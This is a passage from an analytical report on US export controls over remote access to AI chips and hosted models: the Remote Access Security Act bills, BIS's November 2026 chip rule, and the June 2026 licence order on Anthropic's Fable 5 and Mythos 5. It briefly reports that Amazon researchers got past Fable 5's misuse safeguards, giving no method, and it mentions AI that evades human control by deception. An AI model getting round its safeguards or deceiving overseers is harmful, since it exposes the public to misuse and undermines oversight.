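Distillation gives a developer training data, but the developer still needs chips to train a model on it. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in other countries. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rules already forbade such smuggling, but renting was a harder problem because it seemed to be legal.

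Members of Congress proposed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access directly. It had not become law by November 2026, when BIS issued a rule that instead attaches conditions to the chips. Both were written mainly for rented chips, but some of their wording could also cover hosted models.

### The House bill

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) in April 2025. The House had passed a bill of the same name in September 2024, according to Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, but it never became law.

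The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines "remote access" by five conditions:

- A foreign person gets access to an item that is under US jurisdiction for the purposes of ECRA, the main statute on dual-use exports.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
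- The Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The last condition is the main limit on the power, but it is weak because "could pose" is a low standard and the text gives no examples of a serious risk. The text also doesn't specify whether the Secretary has to decide item by item or could make one finding for a whole class of technology.

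The word "negligent" would worry cloud companies because it suggests that BIS could penalise a provider for carelessly giving a forbidden customer access. However, the bill would not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

Most of the remaining text inserts "remote access" into ECRA wherever the statute mentions exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then write rules on remote access, require licences for it and punish violations. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval. Passing the bill would not by itself require anyone to get a licence, because BIS would first have to write a regulation.

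The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

### The Senate bill

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. Their bill, the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has the same title as the House version but gives BIS much less power.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
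|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Service | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
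| Finding by the Secretary | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The Senate bill also gives examples of serious risks. One is training an AI model that makes it substantially easier to build weapons of mass destruction, that attacks computer systems automatically, or that evades human control by deception. Others are accessing tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations and conducting surveillance meant to undermine human rights.

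The senators borrowed their definition of "cloud infrastructure" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which defines "infrastructure as a service" as a service where the customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run software it chooses. NIST has a separate category, software as a service, for customers who use the provider's own application.

Some House members may not have noticed how much the two bills differed. Just before the vote, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and he gave three examples of risky uses. The phrase and the examples come from the Senate bill and are not in the text that the House passed.

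### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters described the bill as closing a loophole. Lawler said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access", so China could use American technology through the cloud. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, states that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill.

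This argument is strong for chips. People buy chips to run calculations, and someone who rents a chip can run the same ones, often without the data centre's owner being able to see what they are. The argument is much weaker for models, because someone with an account gets the model's answers but not its weights. Baumgartner told the House that if the United States can prohibit the export of a technology, it should also be able to control remote access to it. That principle doesn't account for how much less an API customer gets than someone who has a copy of the model.

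Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, so the 22 members who voted no gave no reasons there. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years had rested on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that BIS could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones.

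The House bill also covers far more than the problem its supporters described. As worded, it would let BIS restrict a Canadian's use of an American accounting program if the Secretary found that this could pose a serious risk. No Secretary is likely to do that, but the limit would be political rather than legal. The senators' proposal takes more account of such concerns. It narrows the definition and would require a public report within a year on protecting licence applicants' privacy and keeping compliance costs down. The Secretary would also have to tell Congress how any planned rule might affect American cloud companies' competitiveness.

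As of mid-November 2026, the bill had not become law, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate has not passed the House bill when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in the new Congress.

### Whether either bill would cover a hosted model

The two bills give different answers for the user in Seoul who queries a model in Virginia.

The House bill could apply to a foreign person who sends prompts over the internet to a closed model in a US data centre from somewhere else. The model's weights, the software that runs them and the chips are all possible "items", because everything in the United States is under the EAR unless an exclusion such as publication applies. It is harder to say whether sending a prompt gives the user "access" to any of them, and the bill does not define the word.

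A laboratory could argue that someone who never sees the weights has no access to them. That argument works under the existing definition of a release, which depends on whether technology is revealed, but it works less well under the bill, which is meant to regulate people who use an item without receiving it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't see their design either, and the bill is plainly meant to cover that company. Baker McKenzie reads the House definition as including software as a service, which is closer to a hosted model than rented chips are.

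The House bill would therefore probably let BIS require a licence for API access, once the Secretary had made the risk finding. It would cover a Korean tourist who queries the model from a hotel in Virginia, since she is a foreign person outside the data centre. The best counterargument is that a court might read "access" more narrowly, because the sponsors spoke mostly about chips and infrastructure. But Huizenga also said the bill would let administrations restrict China's cloud-based access to "our most advanced AI technologies", which could easily include models.

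The Senate bill would not cover the user in Seoul, because she is not from one of the four countries and is not renting infrastructure. A company in Shanghai using the same API would be a "foreign person of concern", but it too would be using the provider's application rather than running its own software on rented machines.

The other three cases are easier. Copying the weights to Seoul is already an export, so BIS can regulate it without either bill. Emailing an answer abroad gives the recipient text but no access to the model, so only the existing rules on technology apply. The Chinese firm that rents chips in Malaysia falls under both definitions if the Secretary makes the finding, and would even if the chips were in Virginia.

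The removal of ECCN 4E091, the list entry for model weights, affects the two bills differently. The Senate bill covers only listed items, so it has not been able to apply to weights since November 2026. Putting weights back on the list would not bring in an ordinary API, because the bill is limited to infrastructure. It would matter for a provider that rented out whole machines with a closed model installed, since the customer would be renting infrastructure and using a listed item through it.

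The House bill's definition does not depend on the control list, but many licence requirements do. Suppose Congress passed the bill and BIS only applied its existing list-based requirements to remote access. If 4E091 were still in force, people querying a covered model from almost any country might need a licence or an exception, because that entry applied to every destination. Without it, the weights would not trigger a requirement for a user in Seoul. To control that access, BIS would have to list weights again, write a new control on particular uses or users, or argue that API customers are using the chips, which are still on the list. The chip argument would affect customers in Shanghai much more than those in Seoul, because the chips generally do not need a licence for South Korea.

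### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's Remote Access Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to or for restricted-country companies. Here, that term means companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

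"Large" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. National Law Review calculates that any of the following would exceed the threshold:

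- 758 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips
- 574 AMD MI325X chips
- 334 Nvidia B200 chips
- five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 B200 chips each

This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. They would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights, but only about six days to train a trillion-parameter student model on as many answers as MiniMax allegedly collected. A company using a cluster just under this size can't train a frontier model from scratch, but it can do a good deal of distillation.

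The law firms describe the count slightly differently. WilmerHale counts the access that restricted-country companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding their access together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount that the centre provides to "a" restricted-country company. If ten Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s from the same centre, only the first reading would require a licence.

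Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but if it joined the chips into one system to train a large model, BIS could argue that the company had linked the centres itself.

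The most demanding part of the rule may be the checks on customers. A company selling servers to a Malaysian data centre must find out how the centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. This reverses the usual rule under weapons end-use controls, where a supplier with little information about a customer often has no "knowledge" and so needs no licence.

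BIS also wants the condition to apply after the chips are sold. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell buyers that providing that much computing power to restricted-country companies later will require BIS's permission. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case.

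BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, as on shopping and social media sites. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new content don't qualify. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent chips abroad to choose which shoes to show a shopper, but if it used them for a chatbot, it or its supplier might need a licence. Katten warns that the exception may be unreliable, because BIS's explanation of the rule seems to let data centres continue serving recommender systems for only 90 days without a licence.

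The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but WilmerHale and Katten list only the five countries. The exemption for American companies does not apply to section 744.24, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia can buy chips without a licence only while it keeps its Chinese customers below the threshold.

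### When a data centre's customer supplies models

Section 744.24 covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-country company, and BIS interprets "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains that the rule covers data centres whose direct customer is from an unrestricted country if that customer trains "SI" models for a restricted-country company, participates in training them, or is "providing SI models to" such a company. SI stands for "super intelligence", the rule's term for AI.

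Training is straightforward. If a Singapore company rents 2,000 H100s and uses them to train a model for a Chinese client, the computing is for the client even though the rental contract does not name it. "Providing" models is more ambiguous, because it could mean handing over the weights or answering queries through an API. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to remote access used to "train or supply models that are provided to" restricted-country companies, wording that could also mean either.

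The second meaning fits the rule better. Copying a file of weights takes so little computing power that if "providing" meant only that, it would almost never bring anyone near 12 million TPP. Running a model for a large Chinese customer can occupy hundreds of chips, and those chips are, in the ordinary sense, being used for that customer. It would also be strange to require a licensed data centre when a Chinese company runs an open model on rented chips, but not when a Singapore firm runs the same model on the same chips for that company.

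The rule may not restrict API access. The words about providing models come from BIS's explanation, not the regulation itself, and BIS did not define remote access in the rule. An API customer doesn't control the chips or choose the software that runs on them. BIS wrote expressly about API access in January 2025, so a provider could argue that it would have done the same here if it meant to restrict APIs. Still, a provider that ignored the broader reading would be taking a considerable risk.

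On that reading, the location of the chips matters more than who made the model or who uses it. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 applies only to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. Chips in an American data centre have not left the country, so the rule does not cover their use.

| Service | Chips in Virginia | Chips in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
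| A laboratory answers queries from a user in Seoul | No licence | No licence, unless the user is acting for a restricted-country company |
| A laboratory answers queries from a Chinese company | No licence | Probably a licence above the threshold |
| A Singapore firm runs an open Chinese model for a Chinese company | No licence | Probably a licence above the threshold |
| A Chinese company rents chips to train its own model | No licence | A licence above the threshold |

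The table shows only the effect of section 744.24. Some of the results are odd. A Chinese company may need a licensed data centre to use a Chinese open model in Malaysia, while an American laboratory can sell it access to a stronger closed model from Virginia without needing a licence under this rule. The Chinese company could even rent thousands of chips in Virginia, which is closer to the problem the House bill's supporters described than API access is.

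The rule gives model providers a reason to serve Chinese customers from the United States. Google, which allowed Chinese-owned companies to use its models in Singapore and Hong Kong, may now need to know which data centre handles each company's requests. Many providers send requests to whichever site has spare capacity, so one customer's queries might go to Virginia in the morning and Malaysia in the afternoon. It is unclear whether BIS would count the chips in Virginia towards the threshold if the provider ran the two sites as one system.

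It is also unclear how to measure access to a shared service. Suppose a laboratory runs its model on 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, with a total TPP of about 158 million. If Chinese companies' queries take up 5 per cent of the capacity, their share is 7.9 million, which is below the threshold they would reach at about 7.6 per cent. But any of their queries could go to any chip, so BIS might count all 158 million. Counting only their share seems more sensible, because counting the total would require a licence for a single Chinese customer who sent one query a day.

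If BIS counts shares, the rule will hardly affect distillation. Writing one token with a model of 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. On a model that size, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would have taken about 5 × 10²¹ operations if they averaged 2,000 tokens each. At a tenth of peak speed, 758 H100s could do that in less than a day, and about 20 could do it in a month. BIS might treat a reseller who collects answers for a Chinese developer as "participating in the training" of that developer's model, but the reseller would use far too little computing power to reach the threshold.

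### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law to regulate remote access, and considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without one. Lawler and McCormick had also presented their bills as filling a gap in BIS's powers.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. A chip is an item, sending it abroad is an export, and BIS has long made exports depend on how the buyer will use the goods. Blocking a shipment of servers to a data centre that will rent them to Chinese companies is much like blocking a shipment of pumps to a weapons factory. The rule is somewhat more unusual when it applies to a data centre that already has the chips and takes on a Chinese customer. BIS calls this a change of end use and therefore an in-country transfer, a category it has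 applied to changes of use since 2016.

BIS's authority is least clear for data centres that had such customers before the rule took effect. BIS tells them to get a licence within 90 days to continue, even though they are not importing or moving anything or changing what they do. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specifically identify which prohibition these licences would lift. For these operators, BIS seems to be licensing the service itself, although it previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

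BIS also argues that some rentals were never legal. A rule that took effect in November 2023 (BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023)) required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS now says that "for" always included shipments on such a company's behalf, whether the company bought the chips through someone else or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than half of its computing power.

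Suppose an American supplier shipped 2,000 H100s to Malaysia in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 1,200 of them. On BIS's reading, the supplier needed a licence because the Chinese company had 60 per cent of the capacity. If the company had rented 900, or 45 per cent, the supplier would not have needed one on that ground. Today the supplier would need a licence in either case, because even 900 H100s exceed the new threshold.

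BIS's reading is reasonable for a data centre built to serve a single Chinese tenant, since "for" is broader than "to". The 50 per cent test is harder to defend. It comes from BIS's 2026 explanation, and National Law Review observes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention supplying computing power as a service. The reading also fits badly with BIS's May 2025 statement on training models, which tied the licence requirement to weapons or military-intelligence uses. If most large rentals already needed a licence for a simpler reason, it is surprising that BIS did not mention it.

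Companies were also confused because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement into a different section of the EAR, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies couldn't tell whether it had suspended the older requirement too. BIS issued guidance on the point only in June 2026, and it now advises companies that violated the 2023 requirement to report themselves, although doing so may mean accepting a reading of the law that they would rather dispute. Katten recommends that companies talk to a lawyer before reporting.

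The way the government produced the rule added to the doubts. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments. All this makes it harder to present the rule as BIS's own settled view of its powers, though it doesn't make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it.

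A company challenging the rule in court would face a further obstacle, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency decisions. The company could still argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute altogether, but such cases are hard to win. Companies can also send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS could change the rule in response.

Even if BIS wins every part of this argument, its authority will still depend on exported chips. A model running in Virginia uses no exported chip, so BIS would have no chip export to attach a condition to. To require a licence for foreign access to that model, BIS would need a new power such as the one in the House bill, an existing end-use control that covers the customer, or a theory that answering a query is itself an export.

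## The June 2026 order that required a licence for access to two models

The Commerce Department had already acted on the theory that answering a query is an export. On 12 June 2026, five months before the chip rule, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, which customers used over the internet. He withdrew the order 18 days later. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

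### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software.

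Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export or deemed re-export" of either model, to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Some of Anthropic's own engineers were foreign persons. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

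Anthropic could still serve Americans under the order, but it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about ten that evening it had switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available, as it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models.

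| Date | Licence for Fable 5 | Licence for Mythos 5 | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | None | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | For any foreign person | For any foreign person | Neither, once Anthropic had switched them off |
| 26 June | For any foreign person | For foreign persons outside the exempt groups | Mythos 5, at approved US organisations |
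| 30 June | None | None | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | None | None | Fable 5 for the public worldwide, Mythos 5 at approved US organisations |

Accounts differ on how completely the order ended. S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July that BIS had "partially reversed" it, which describes the letter of 26 June but not the one of 30 June. Fox Business quotes Lutnick as saying on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". The confusion probably arose because Mythos 5 was still available to few users. Anthropic had never put the model on general sale, and wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for its other American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some say over who got Mythos 5 even after it stopped requiring a licence.

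Lutnick also kept the power to reimpose the requirement, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that he had done so. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored in November. It is less clear how many of the foreign partners have regained access to Mythos 5.

### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon told the government on 11 June. They disagree about how serious the bypass was.

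David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, publicly gave the government's account. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that he said a highly credible partner of both the company and the government had found the flaw. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In the letter itself, Lutnick cited a danger from abroad. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

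Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. It said the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It later tested weaker models, and several of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

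The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. An official told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat. Each account comes from an unnamed person with an interest in it. The claim in Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release beforehand also comes from one such person, described as close to the company.

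Anthropic has the better evidence on the size of the flaw, because it named the models it had compared and the government published nothing. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the original safeguards and the improved ones Anthropic added in June extraordinarily strong.

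Even a minor finding can be a reason to worry. Amazon's researchers needed only a few days to get past the safeguards, and officials could reasonably wonder what a foreign intelligence service would manage in a month. Anthropic describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and it concedes that no safeguard is likely to be perfect. The best case for acting at once comes from the export lawyer Loveless, who argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export and debate the technical merits afterwards. That caution led to the recall of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

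The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration had approved it. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company quickly when the government asked. The claim about the agency comes only from the Post. If it is right, it would help explain why Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed.

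Some people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled Anthropic out again. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. The quick withdrawal of the order also makes a campaign to punish the company less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

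### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, he relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR.

Section 4817, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, requires the President to lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify technologies essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) authorises the Commerce Department to put interim controls on those technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

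Paragraph (b) of the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22, allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user of one of about ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If BIS had strictly applied the section's presumption that licence applications will be denied, a hospital in Seoul that wanted to regain access to Fable 5 would have faced the same obstacle as a military supplier in Shanghai.

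BIS defines a military-intelligence *use* narrowly, as making, running or maintaining weapons and similar military items in support of an intelligence body. If a Chinese officer used Fable 5 to break into a bank, that might not meet the definition, but he would still be a military-intelligence *user* if he worked for a covered organisation. Either the use or the user is enough to trigger the licence requirement.

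Section 744.22(b), the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS act overnight by letter, but only because of a danger from the listed countries. Section 4817, the statute on emerging technologies, suits a worldwide control much better because it concerns technologies, but Congress attached an interagency process to it. Lutnick's order combined the speed of the first with a worldwide reach that only the second could easily justify. It isn't obvious that the department can combine the two powers without meeting the limits on each.

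The more basic problem is that both provisions apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and neither makes using a hosted model one of these. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick was using authorities not designed for AI systems that the public reaches through an API. He also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

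Section 744.6, which controls support by US persons, might have been a better basis for the order, because BIS could have issued a notice under it without treating a query as an export. But BIS would still have had to explain how serving a customer such as a dentist in Toronto could help Chinese military intelligence, so the section would hardly have justified an order this broad.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have a defence, because the EAR exclude published software that is widely available. That defence seems weak because, although hundreds of millions of people could send questions to Fable 5, Anthropic had not given any of them a copy of the model.

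### Weights, dangerous answers or any use

The letter's main sentence requires a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models". Who needed a licence depends on what "models" means here, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible scopes: the weights, dangerous content that the models produce, or any use of them at all.

| Person | If the order covered weights | If it covered dangerous answers | If it covered any use |
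|---|---|---|---|
| A user in Seoul who asks for help with an essay | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| A user in Seoul who asks for unpublished details of a controlled hacking tool | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| An Indian engineer at Anthropic who opens the weights file | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| An Indian engineer at Anthropic who uses the model to tidy her code | No licence | No licence | Licence |
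| An American in Ohio | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The legal basis is strongest for weights, since sending the file abroad is plainly an export. Some of the letter's wording also fits a file better than a chat. HEAL Security's summary lists "sending or taking the model out of the United States" among the transactions that needed a licence. The control list also still had an entry for weights, although Harvard Law Review treats that entry as gone after May 2025.

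But if Lutnick had meant only the weights, Anthropic had no reason to cut off any ordinary customers. The government could have told the company so on the first evening, yet in the accounts of the talks nobody did for 18 days. The second letter is stronger evidence that he meant access as well. Reddie quotes Lutnick as writing that safeguards were in place "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", and he lifted the licence requirement for exports to those partners. He was plainly treating access as the export. He also kept the full restriction on Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. Treating the two differently makes little sense if the order covered only weights, but it does make sense if it covered two services with different safeguards.

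The order may have been aimed at the models' dangerous answers. That reading fits the government's concern better than it fits the wording of Lutnick's letter, which doesn't mention answers. On Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown offers one narrower interpretation, that BIS wanted to address what the models could produce for hackers, not to claim authority over AI models in general. Even if some answers count as "technology", the government would have to say which controlled items the information was for, and Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review both point out that the letter doesn't identify any.

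The letters taken together are best interpreted as covering any use, which is how Anthropic understood the order. This interpretation also has the weakest legal basis, because it goes against BIS's own letters to cloud companies.

A court that wanted to uphold the order might therefore have read it as a control on weights. The government would have won the case, but every customer abroad could have gone back to using both models the same day, which the order was meant to prevent.

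Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the nationality rule was incidental because the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. Sacks's own account partly supports this. The administration first asked the company to fix or withdraw the model, which would have affected Americans too, and turned to export law only after Amodei refused. No official has said publicly that the government intended the shutdown to include Americans.

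### A rule about ten countries, applied to every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the order also applied to Canadians, Koreans and Anthropic's British researchers. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd and notes that the letter does not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks BIS had a factual basis for finding a risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but it found no precedent for using such a risk to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

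The government's best reply relies on the section's wording, which covers the risk of "diversion to" military-intelligence users "wherever located". A Russian officer can open an account from Vienna, and Chinese developers had already reached Anthropic's models through resellers. If a provider cannot tell who its customers are, a licence requirement limited to ten countries will stop only customers who disclose that they are there. Anthropic's statement that it could not verify nationality strengthens this argument.

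The reply justifies looking beyond the ten countries, but not Lutnick's distinction between Americans and foreigners. Diversion depends on what a customer does with access, and an American can resell an account as easily as a Canadian can. The order left Americans legally free to use both models but restricted Anthropic's foreign engineers, whose names, addresses and work the company knew, and some of whom it may have needed to repair the safeguards. BIS's power also covers only "specific" exports. The government could argue that two models from one company are specific enough, but an order covering every foreigner is hard to call specific.

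Checking every customer's identity would have addressed the risk of diversion more directly. But Anthropic could not have built a system to do that in 90 minutes, or even in the few hours it actually had.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published, asked for the evidence behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk and the names of those who had tested the model. The members asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had held them to the same standard. They also asked who in the administration could restore access, and by what criteria.

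The members' sharpest legal question was whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they understood section 4817(b)(2)(B) to require before it identifies a technology as emerging and controls it. If it had not, they asked what allowed it to skip that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to issue an is-informed letter.

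That is a good answer for section 744.22(b), which gives BIS alone the power to inform a company, but a poor one for section 4817, where Congress named those same departments as part of the process. Kessler could say that an *interim* control is one the government imposes before the full process ends, since it would be of little use otherwise. But the process would at least have to identify the technology at some stage, and the department withdrew the order without announcing that anyone had identified it.

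Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His account seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that CAISI found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both could be true if CAISI tested the safeguards only after 12 June, or if it rated them highly but still thought the remaining risk too great. The department has not published an assessment that would resolve the question.

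The only known lawsuit came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA allows and asked the court to cancel it. The shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

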